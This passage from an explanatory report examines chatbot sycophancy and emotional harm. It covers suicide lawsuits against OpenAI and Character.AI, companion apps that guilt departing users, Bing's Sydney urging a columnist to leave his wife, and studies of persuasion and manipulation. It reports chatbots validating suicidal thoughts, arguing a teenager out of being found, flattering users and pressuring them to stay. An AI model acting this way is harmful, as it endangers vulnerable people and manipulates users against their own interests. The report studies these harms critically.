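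Finally, each modelled bot flatters at a fixed rate and reacts only to the user's latest opinion, whereas real chatbots change as a conversation grows. Over 116 turns with Lee, GPT-4o became more compliant and GPT-5.2 became less compliant. Mehta and colleagues found in real logs that a chatbot was more likely to endorse a delusion if it had done so earlier. The fixed rate probably makes the model overstate the harm from the best chatbots and understate the harm from the worst. It also makes the informed user's task easier than in real life, because she can learn from the bot's early replies how far to trust it. If a bot became more sycophantic later, relying on those early replies would lead her to trust it too much.

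## Suicides after chatbot conversations and the courtroom defence of misuse

Researchers can vary how much a simulated chatbot flatters and measure the effect on a simulated belief, but a court has to work out what led to a single real death after it has happened. Since 2024, families in the United States have sued chatbot companies over suicides. In one of these cases, OpenAI has formally responded that the user, a 16-year-old who had started out asking for help with his homework, misused its product.

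### Adam Raine

Most of what is public about Adam Raine's conversations comes from the *First Amended Complaint* that his parents' lawyers, Edelson PC, filed against OpenAI and Sam Altman. As in Allan Brooks's case, the quoted messages are much better evidence than the claims about the company's motives. But the lawyers chose which messages to quote.

Raine lived in California with his parents and three siblings. In September 2024 he began using ChatGPT regularly for geometry, chemistry and history, and in October he used it to study for his driving test. Late that autumn he asked it why he felt lonely and anxious but not sad. He told it that his dog and grandmother had died and he lived mainly for his family. When he wrote that he found the thought of suicide calming, ChatGPT replied that many anxious people take comfort in such thoughts.

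By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. He told it that it was his only friend, except perhaps his brother. Tuquero (2025) reports for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that ChatGPT wrote a 384-word reply, in which it told him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", while it had seen everything and was still his friend.

His parents allege that ChatGPT had also been giving him information about suicide methods since January, and that he made several attempts. After one, he wrote that he had tried to get his mother to notice and she had said nothing. ChatGPT answered that he was not invisible to it. Days later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and suggested that their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him.

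Five days before his death on 11 April 2025, he worried that his parents would blame themselves. ChatGPT told him that he did not owe anyone his survival and offered to help him write a note. In their last exchange, it answered practical questions and described his wish to die as human and his own, though it also asked him to hold off and talk.

The exchange about leaving a sign is the most important for working out where the harm began. In much of the rest, Raine brought up an idea and ChatGPT went along with it, but here he proposed something that might have saved him and ChatGPT argued against it. Neither his request nor simple sycophancy can explain that reply, since a chatbot that merely agreed with him would have told him to leave the sign.

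The complaint's statistics are harder to interpret. Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, but ChatGPT wrote much longer messages, and any referral to a suicide hotline presumably counts as a mention. The moderation figures are more informative. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's automated system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. The weekly number rose from two or three in December to more than 20 in April, but none of the flags ended a conversation.

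### Working as designed

The Raines allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to remember personal details, sound human and validate whatever the user felt, and that it worked as designed. Their main evidence of intent is a series of changes to OpenAI's written rules.

| Date | Rule on suicide and self-harm, as the complaint quotes it |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse, with a reply such as "I can't answer that" |
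| 8 May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| 12 February 2025 | Self-harm moves from the list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care; the model must still not encourage or enable it |

The family's lawyers see these changes as a decision to put engagement ahead of safety. A kinder interpretation is possible, because a flat refusal can leave a frightened person with nobody to talk to, and the later rules also required the model to point people towards help. The quoted rules show that OpenAI meant ChatGPT to stay in such conversations. But they contain no instruction to talk a boy out of being found by his family, and encouraging or enabling self-harm was banned, so that part of its behaviour looks unintended.

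Tests that didn't involve Raine also showed a weakness in GPT-4o. When OpenAI tested the model with single prompts, it got a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions, but in later tests with several rounds of conversation it scored 73.5%. The weakness would therefore have been there for other users too. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. But the family's lawyers call this explanation a distraction. They say that ChatGPT sometimes gave Raine no warning even in a first exchange, and they blame the removal of the old refusal rule.

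The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". This is weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI was describing the late-April update, which reached users about two weeks after Raine died. GG, the milder version before it, dated from late March, so it could have affected at most the last two weeks of his conversations.

### OpenAI's answer

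OpenAI filed its answer in San Francisco on 25 November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that if anything could be called a cause, the harm resulted "in whole or in part" from Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to the NBC News report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

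OpenAI gave several grounds for this in its filing. *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* (Davies, 2025) reports that the company faulted Raine for using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and for getting around its protective measures. According to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the terms of service also forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and state that people use it at their own risk and should not rely on it as their only source of truth.

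OpenAI also disputed that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It said the full chat history showed ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used it and that people had ignored his cries for help, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The point about his history is supported by the family's own complaint, which quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

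OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats and that the company had given the court the full transcripts under seal. A December update added that the family wanted to keep only some of the transcripts sealed.

The 100 referrals count in OpenAI's favour, because a chatbot that tended to isolate Raine would be unlikely to have kept referring him elsewhere. But he mentioned suicide 213 times, so even if each referral answered a different mention, about half the mentions got no referral. A referral also does limited good if the rest of the conversation undermines it. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while carrying on the conversation doesn't interrupt harmful engagement.

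Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, replied that OpenAI had ignored the most damaging facts: the hurried launch of GPT-4o, the two changes to the rules, and the messages that steered Raine away from telling his parents. The lawyers objected that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Silberling, 2025, *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*).

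Neither side in this case argues that the model was misaligned. OpenAI blames the user, and the family blames the design. Blaming an unwanted tendency in the model would require OpenAI to admit a fault in its product and the family to give up its best evidence of bad intent. Yet the quoted rules and the test results fit an unwanted tendency at least as well as they fit either side's account.

### Whether it was misuse

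Some of Raine's later requests may fit AI researchers' definition of misuse. If he asked for information to use in hurting himself, he was using ChatGPT for a purpose OpenAI had forbidden.

The definition of misuse doesn't fit the relationship as a whole. He came for help with chemistry, and according to the complaint, his use of ChatGPT grew along with his despair. The definition fits the exchange about leaving a sign even less, because he was in effect asking to be stopped. Misuse can account for what a user requests and for a model's compliance, but not for replies that go beyond the request or against it.

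Misuse raises a different question in product liability law, where a maker has to design for both ordinary use and the wrong uses it could reasonably expect. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses when stood on may be defective even though chairs are for sitting on. A maker can escape liability if the misuse was so unusual that nobody could have expected it, which is why "unforeseeable" matters more than the words around it in OpenAI's answer.

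OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that this use was unforeseeable. It says on its website that it has trained its models since early 2023 to steer people who want to hurt themselves towards help. Its terms ban such conversations, which means it expected them, and the complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Raine's age. Even the hundred referrals count against OpenAI on this point, because they show that its system repeatedly detected the danger.

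The phrase "in whole or in part" gives OpenAI a fallback defence, because California juries can divide fault between the parties. If a jury put a quarter of the fault on Raine, OpenAI would still lose, but his parents' damages would shrink by about a quarter. This makes the law more flexible than a scheme that assigns every harm to either misuse or misalignment.

### Defect and cause

The Raines bring seven claims, and the central ones allege a defective design and a failure to warn. A product has a design defect if it is dangerous even when the maker builds it exactly as planned. California juries can ask whether a product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweigh the benefits, considering any feasible safer design. The family does not have to show that OpenAI was careless under strict liability, but must do so for negligence claims, which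 therefore depend on what the company knew and did.

The other suits rely on the same theories. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after the move to GPT-4o. Tuquero reports that Shamblin's conversations began with recipes and coursework, and that he and the chatbot eventually told each other "I love you".

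A family that proves a defect must also prove that the defect caused the death. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act, so that an earlier wrong does not legally count as the cause of the death. They make exceptions, for instance when the wrong left the person unable to resist the impulse, or when the defendant had a special duty of care, as a hospital has towards a patient. The lawsuits describe ChatGPT as a confidant or therapist partly because such a role makes a duty of care easier to argue.

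In a civil case, a family must show that the product more likely than not caused the death, which can be hard even when the product does kill people. Suppose that, among a large group of vulnerable users, 10 would die by suicide in a year if they used a careful chatbot and 15 would die if they used a flawed one. (These figures are invented.) The flaw causes five of the 15 deaths, but any one family can show only a one-in-three chance that it caused theirs. With statistics alone, a family can meet the standard only if the flaw more than doubles the risk. A detailed transcript can be stronger evidence, because it may show what the person was about to do before a particular reply. Raine's message about leaving a sign is evidence of this kind, though nobody can know whether his family would have found the sign in time.

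### Sewell Setzer and the question of speech

The first prominent case of this kind in the United States involved a different company, which chose a different defence. Its app, Character.AI, lets people talk to fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, began using it in April 2023 and became attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that the character drew him into romantic and sexualised role-play, and that he withdrew from his friends and lost interest in sport. His parents noticed the change and sent him to a therapist.

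When he wrote about suicide, the character sometimes pleaded with him not to hurt himself. Garcia alleges that another time it dismissed a doubt he had raised. In their last conversation, in February 2024, the character asked him to come home to her. He asked what would happen if he came right away, the character urged him to, and he died moments later.

Raine's chatbot replied to open statements about suicide, whereas the last message to Setzer makes sense as an ordinary line in a love story. Under Google DeepMind's scheme, that message would probably count partly as a mistake, since its danger came from what "home" meant to Setzer that evening. The mistake was not wholly innocent, because he had already written about suicide to the same character, and a careful listener would have remembered.

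Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, in October 2024. The company denied her allegations. In January 2025 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech rules out this kind of liability for media and technology companies (George Mason University presentation, 2026).

This argument was serious because American courts have been reluctant to treat the ideas in a book or a song as a defective product. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne record for their son's suicide. Unlike a record, which plays the same words to everyone, a chatbot generates its replies for one person in response to what that person has just disclosed, and no human author has decided to say those words.

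In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She held only that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage. That is narrower than rejecting the First Amendment argument, which is how Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes her ruling. She also accepted that the app counted as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

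That line is hard to apply to sycophancy. A single flattering reply looks like expression, but a tendency to flatter that appears across thousands of unrelated users, and changes when the company retrains the model, looks much more like a property of the app. To stay on the product side of the line, a plaintiff therefore needs evidence of how the model responds to many users, which one family's transcript can't provide.

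No higher court reviewed the ruling in Garcia's case. In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her on undisclosed terms. By then Character Technologies had barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

### The litigation up to December 2026

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Brooks's and Shamblin's cases among them. Coordination means one court handles the shared preparation for trial. The court found that the suits raise common questions of law and fact, as Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports, but it did not decide any of them. In *An update on our mental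 health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out much of what happened.

More suits followed.

| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiff | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | State of Florida | OpenAI harmed children, gave information to school shooters and offered guidance on self-harm |
| 11 June | Kristie Carrier, mother of Alice, 24, from Montreal | ChatGPT validated her daughter's suicidal thoughts |
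| July | A disabled man with bipolar disorder | ChatGPT encouraged manic thinking that led to a suicide attempt |
| October | Family of Mathias Habib, 15 | ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering |
| October | Mariah Hill and Garrett Works | Months of manipulation led to psychosis |

According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), ChatGPT at first told Alice Carrier to contact a crisis hotline or the emergency services. When she answered that hotlines did not help, it echoed her. If the lawsuit quotes the exchange fairly, the model gave the right advice and dropped it once the user disagreed, which bears directly on sycophancy. Her mother also alleges that the conversations deepened as updates made ChatGPT sound more human, and Shamblin's family says something similar about GPT-4o. The timing of these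 updates would be useful evidence if the user had stayed the same, but a person's illness may also get worse over the same months.

OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the version Carrier had used was no longer available. By then, her mother's lawyers counted 18 similar suits in the coordinated proceeding.

If the allegations are accurate, Habib's case is the hardest to reconcile with a defence of misuse. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says that he was a healthy boy with no history of mental illness, that ChatGPT led him, "unprompted", into conversations about death as freedom, and that the police found no family or emotional cause. This account comes from one side's press release, and a full transcript could confirm or refute the claim that ChatGPT acted "unprompted".

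Florida was the first US state to sue OpenAI, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman as well as the company. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports on the July case. The plaintiff in that case survived, so he could in principle testify about how the replies affected him, which the family of someone who has died cannot do.

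OpenAI failed to stop a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, which is proceeding alongside one brought for the mother he killed, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In a stalking case in April, a judge ordered the company to keep a man's account blocked and to give his chat logs to the woman who was suing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Neither decision settles whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death, and no verdict on that question has been reported in any of the coordinated cases.

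National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) interprets the coordination as a sign that AI harm has moved from isolated complaints to large-scale product litigation. The coordination may also let lawyers compare how GPT-4o responded to many people who had never met, which is more useful for finding out where these tendencies come from.

### What legislators propose

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. The classification would apply nationwide, but developers could still raise the free-speech defence, because a statute cannot override the Constitution.

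A California law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault, including the user, as OpenAI does in the Raine case.

Carrier's mother is asking the court to award damages and to require OpenAI to end conversations about self-harm automatically. According to Edelson PC, clinicians recommended a gentler response in a September 2025 open letter. They said ChatGPT should immediately tell the user that it is not human and direct them to someone they trust or, in the United States, to the 988 crisis line, which takes calls and texts.

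### The many causes of suicide

The best argument against these lawsuits starts from how little anyone understands suicide. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* points out that experienced psychiatrists lose patients who gave no warning. In one literature review, about half of those who died had denied suicidal intent in the preceding week or month. The article describes a woman whose attempt was so sudden that she would truthfully have denied suicidal thoughts at her last appointment. If doctors can't explain such deaths, it argues, lawyers and journalists should not be confident that a chatbot caused one.

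This caution is reasonable because so many people are involved. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in their conversations with ChatGPT. Some of them would die even if every reply were perfect, and a family that searched the phone afterwards would find a conversation about suicide. The cases that reach court are also the ones with the most disturbing messages. Other cases can go unnoticed, since the Raines found their son's conversations only because they searched his devices.

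Some people also say that a chatbot kept them alive. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These students had kept using the app and were judging its effect on themselves, but their accounts should be taken as seriously as a family's. In a comment on the Techdirt article, a reader who had attempted suicide wrote that automatic hotline messages shut down the conversations that suicidal people need. If that experience is common, Carrier's proposed rule could also cause harm.

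This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot caused any particular death, but step 5 of the argument is a claim about rates. Being unable to predict who will die doesn't show that nothing affects the risk. Doctors recommend treatments that lower the suicide rate even though they can't name the patients they saved. Techdirt itself accepts that a chatbot could make things worse for someone in crisis by validating their hopelessness.

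People who make this argument also tend to compare having a chatbot with having none. By that comparison, ChatGPT might well have helped more people than it harmed. Step 5 is a comparison with the same chatbot without the tendency, much as courts consider a safer design in design-defect cases. A version of ChatGPT that urged Raine to let his family find out could have kept all the benefits that other users report.

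### What a verdict could settle

If a jury finds for the Raines on defective design, it will have decided that GPT-4o was unreasonably dangerous and that the danger was probably a substantial factor in Adam's death. That would be a significant finding about steps 3 to 5 of the argument, at least in one person's case. It would reveal much less about where the tendency came from. Under strict liability, a company is liable for a defect whether the cause was its reward signals, its written rules or the text the model first learned from, so the jury would not need to decide which.

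A verdict for OpenAI could be even less informative. The jury might decide that Raine would have died anyway, or that his use was unforeseeable, but the model could still have had a harmful tendency in either case. An appeal court might rule that a chatbot's output is protected speech, which would end many of these suits without anyone examining the model.

The negligence claims could reveal more because they depend on what OpenAI knew, which gives the families a reason to demand internal test results, records of how the company trained GPT-4o, and messages between the staff who worked on it. Claims of deliberate encouragement, such as those in the October suits, would require proof that somebody at the company intended the encouragement, and the public evidence for that is thin. A settlement usually ends the search for internal documents. Garcia's lawsuit produced an important early ruling,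 but it ended without any court deciding why the character on her son's phone wrote what it did.

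## Companion apps that pressure users to stay

The app Sewell Setzer used is a companion app, a chatbot product sold as a friend, partner or confidant. Companies make money from such apps through subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they usually gain when people stay longer, even when a user wants to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how the companions reply when users say goodbye.

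Some people say goodbye to chatbots before they leave. In three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and among the longest conversations the share passed half. The users most absorbed in a chat are therefore the most likely to tell the app they are leaving.

### Twelve hundred goodbyes

The team tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four rounds of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two people sorted them by hand. (The paper calls these "real farewells", but only the apps were real.)

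PolyBuzz companions put emotional pressure on the user in 59% of their replies, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.ai's in 26.5% and Chai's in 13.5%. Flourish, a mental wellness app, did so in none. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish; including it would lower the average to 31%.

The most common form, about a third of the cases, was a complaint that the user was leaving too soon. Human hosts often say "You're leaving already?" just to be polite, so the headline figure includes some fairly mild behaviour. Other replies are harder to excuse. In about a fifth of the cases, the companion suggested that it would suffer if abandoned, and in 13% (roughly 50 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps) it described holding the user back by force.

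### What the pressure did to people

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five lines modelled on the apps' replies. The participant could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

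| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 70 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 43 |

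All five lines kept people longer. The widely quoted finding that pressure raises engagement up to 14 times comes from the last one. People sent 3.6 more messages after it, compared with 0.23 after a neutral farewell, and stayed 82 seconds longer. The multiple is so large mainly because people sent so few messages after the neutral farewell.

In statistical tests, the extra messages people sent were linked to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. The team also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a pressuring line. In three quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. After Jessie begged one participant to stay, the participant told it to take care of itself.

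A company that counts messages would record all of this as success, including the replies from people who were annoyed. Complaints would not correct the problem either, because people did not resent the most effective line, and their intention to quit was no higher after it than after a neutral goodbye.

Because the team assigned the lines at random, this is direct evidence that a chatbot's words changed what real people did, which the tests with simulated users could not provide. But the act was trivial, and the participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes. The curiosity line was just as effective after a five-minute chat, but pleas that rely on guilt may work only after a longer acquaintance. De Freitas had earlier found that about half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their companions, according to Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025). Setzer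 had used Character.ai for ten months before his last conversation.

### Where the pressure came from

De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know how the behaviour arose or whether the apps' designers were aware of it. It has three likely origins. The developer may have wanted it and written it into the companion's instructions. The developer may have rewarded engagement during training without asking for guilt or threats, and the model learned that they work, much as the model in the experiment by Williams and colleagues learned to manipulate users who approved of it. Or the behaviour may come from the text the model first learned from, which includes many scenes of lovers begging each other not to leave.

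| Origin | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The developer wanted it | Instructions or design documents ask for it, and it stops when someone deletes the instruction |
| The developer rewarded engagement | It becomes more common after engagement training, and the reward model scores clinging replies above plain goodbyes |
| The training text | A model with no engagement training does it as soon as it plays a companion, whichever company made it |

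Nearly all of this evidence is inside the companies, and what outsiders can see is suggestive at best. Flourish's companion app let users leave without pressure, so the training text does not make the pressure inevitable. But Flourish is a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras at the time, and its app has a different purpose from the others and presumably different instructions. It lacked the usual reasons either to want the pressure or to reward engagement, so comparing it with the other apps can't show which of the two caused the pressure in them.

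The line in which Jessie grabs the user's arm puts the action between asterisks, as people do in online role-play, so the model probably learned this format from role-play text. That doesn't explain why PolyBuzz pressured users to stay four times as often as Chai did.

The users who write characters may be a fourth party. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the team talked to popular characters picked at random, and users write Character.ai's characters. Someone who writes a jealous boyfriend wants him to be jealous. User-written characters can't explain all of the pressure, since Replika offers a single companion and still applied pressure in 31% of its replies.

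Whether the behaviour counts as misalignment depends on where it came from. If a company instructed its companion chatbot to make departing users feel guilty, the harm would be neither misuse nor misalignment as Google DeepMind defines them, because the developer intended the behaviour. A safety team that checked only whether the model followed the company's intentions would find nothing wrong, even though the model was working against its users.

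If the company rewarded engagement and the chatbot learned, as a side effect, to make users feel guilty for leaving, the behaviour starts out as misalignment. That description becomes harder to defend once the company notices these replies and leaves them in.

### Bing in February 2023

Microsoft's Bing chatbot is the best-known case of a chatbot putting emotional pressure on a user when its developer plainly did not want it to. Microsoft added the chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, to its search engine in early February 2023. On Valentine's Day, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to it for two hours. According to Fortune (2023), it told him that its name was really Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. It also urged him to leave his wife, as Roose recalled a year later in *What happened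 next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*.

Roose had helped set the tone by asking the chatbot about its hidden, darker self, but he had not asked for a declaration of love. When he tried to change the subject, the chatbot returned to its love for him.

Microsoft had little to gain from a search engine that tried to break up users' marriages, and it acted quickly. Gizmodo reported that later that month Bing began ending conversations when people asked about its feelings. Engagement training is an unlikely cause because the new Bing had been public for only about a week, but it can't be ruled out. Fortune also reported that Sydney had rattled users before the launch, so Microsoft had earlier conversations to learn from and may have had some warning of the problem.

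The training text is therefore the most likely origin. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) interprets the conversation as improvised theatre, in which the model builds on whatever its partner offers. In this view, when the model was asked about a secret self, it continued a familiar kind of story about a machine that becomes conscious and falls in love. The explanation fits the transcript well, but testing it would require comparing versions of the model from different stages of training.

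Bing's advice to Roose reads much like a companion's plea not to leave. Bing was acting against what its maker wanted, while the companion may have been doing what its maker wanted, and nobody could tell the difference from the transcripts alone. Developers did get this behaviour under control in general-purpose chatbots, and a year later the complaint Roose heard most often was that they had become too boring.

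### How far a chatbot can move people

Bing unsettled Roose but did not change his mind. Several experiments in 2026 measured how much a chatbot can change people's minds when it tries to.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute with 6,923 people, reports the largest effects. Chatbots and humans argued for a policy in short text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

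The models' advantage came from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited them to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations had disappeared.

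The researchers had told the models to persuade people and had specified which strategy to use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) also told a chatbot to persuade people, but to hide that it was doing so. For eight weeks it argued against participants' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Among 3,160 people, this shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. A week earlier, Tadepalli (2026) had argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects seen in studies were not appearing in the real world.

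This is good news about elections, but it is weaker evidence about companions and delusional spirals. People seldom discuss economic policy in ordinary chats, whereas Allan Brooks spent weeks talking to ChatGPT about his discovery, and a companion's user talks about the relationship itself. The experimental chatbot also argued against what people already thought, which is harder than encouraging them.

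Google DeepMind studied manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, which it also tracks under its safety framework. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and others read one-sided information cards. The researchers always gave Gemini a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other they told it not to deceive.

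In the policy conversations, Gemini used at least one of these techniques in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Despite this difference, the two versions changed people's beliefs and actions about equally often on most measures, and both generally did better than the cards in the policy and finance studies. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less change, which is consistent with the finding that guilt did not keep people talking to Jessie. Disparaging other people and sowing doubt were associated with slightly more change.

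### Why the instruction matters

When researchers tell a model to persuade, they measure its ability to persuade rather than its tendency to do so without being told to. The 8.8% figure comes closest to measuring that tendency, but even in that experiment Gemini had a hidden goal that an ordinary user's chatbot would not have.

A model's ability to persuade can differ widely from its disposition to cause harm. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that Claude models were the most persuasive of seven models on political questions and Grok the least. But in the tests with Lee, the deluded simulated user, Grok did worst and Claude was among the safest, though the two studies may not have used the same versions of the models.

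Removing the instruction to persuade often removes the effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the same models with and without an instruction to argue a side. Models given the instruction changed people's views substantially. Without it, the researchers could rule out the smallest effect they had considered worth finding. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people discussed with ChatGPT-5.5 how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. Nobody had told the model to encourage giving, and the conversation did not change how much people gave.

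Two studies are exceptions. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes one in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events shifted readers' political opinions, although nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade. The shifts were subtle, so they do not necessarily contradict the other results. *Just the Facts* (2026) found a much larger effect. Chatbots that supplied facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.6 points, about as much as chatbots that were told to. Chatbots that had to persuade without facts or arguments were much less effective.

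This suggests that an instruction to persuade works mainly by filling the conversation with arguments for one side. A sycophantic model can do the same without being instructed, by giving users reasons for what they already believe, as the truthful flatterer does in the Bayesian model. Experiments on instructed persuasion would then exaggerate the influence of a chatbot that isn't sycophantic, and could miss much of the influence of one that is.

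Measuring that influence requires finding out what a model does unasked, then testing how that behaviour affects people. De Freitas and colleagues audited how the apps reply to a goodbye when no researcher has told them to apply pressure, and tested replies of that kind on randomly assigned people in an experiment. None of the persuasion experiments is paired with a similar audit.

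## Everyday advice: quarrels, relationships and decisions handed over

Most people who tell a chatbot about their lives want everyday advice and are neither deluded nor in crisis. They ask whether they were wrong to leave a sister off a guest list, or what to text someone they like. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how ordinary chatbots respond by default to such questions, then tested similar replies on people, much as De Freitas and colleagues did with replies to goodbyes. The paper cites a 2025 survey of single Americans in which nearly half of those under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice. Myra Cheng, a doctoral student at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that people around the team were doing the same and were "sometimes being misled by how it tends to take your side".

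### Eleven models and human advisers

The team sent three sets of messages to 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For each model, they set aside the replies that took no clear position and calculated the share of the rest that approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

| Messages | Number | Approval by people | Average approval by models |
|---|---|---|---|
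| General requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors other readers had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

Chatbots' approval rate was 49 percentage points higher than people's, a gap widely reported as "49% more often". On general advice, the models approved more than twice as often as people did.

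The measure leaves out replies without a clear position, which were the majority for both people and models. An earlier version of the study under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the full counts. Of all replies to general requests, people clearly approved in 12%, GPT-4o in 19% and GPT-5 in 39%, while two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, approved about as rarely as people. The chatbots' most consistent fault was that they rarely disapproved. People did so in about 19% of their replies, and no model did so in much more than 7%.

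The human advisers were newspaper columnists and Reddit users who wrote top-voted comments. Strangers on Reddit have no friendship to protect and may win votes by being blunt, so a friend would probably have been gentler. But the comparison partly answers whether the same thing would have happened without a chatbot. An internet forum would often have agreed less readily than a chatbot, at least where the most popular answer prevailed.

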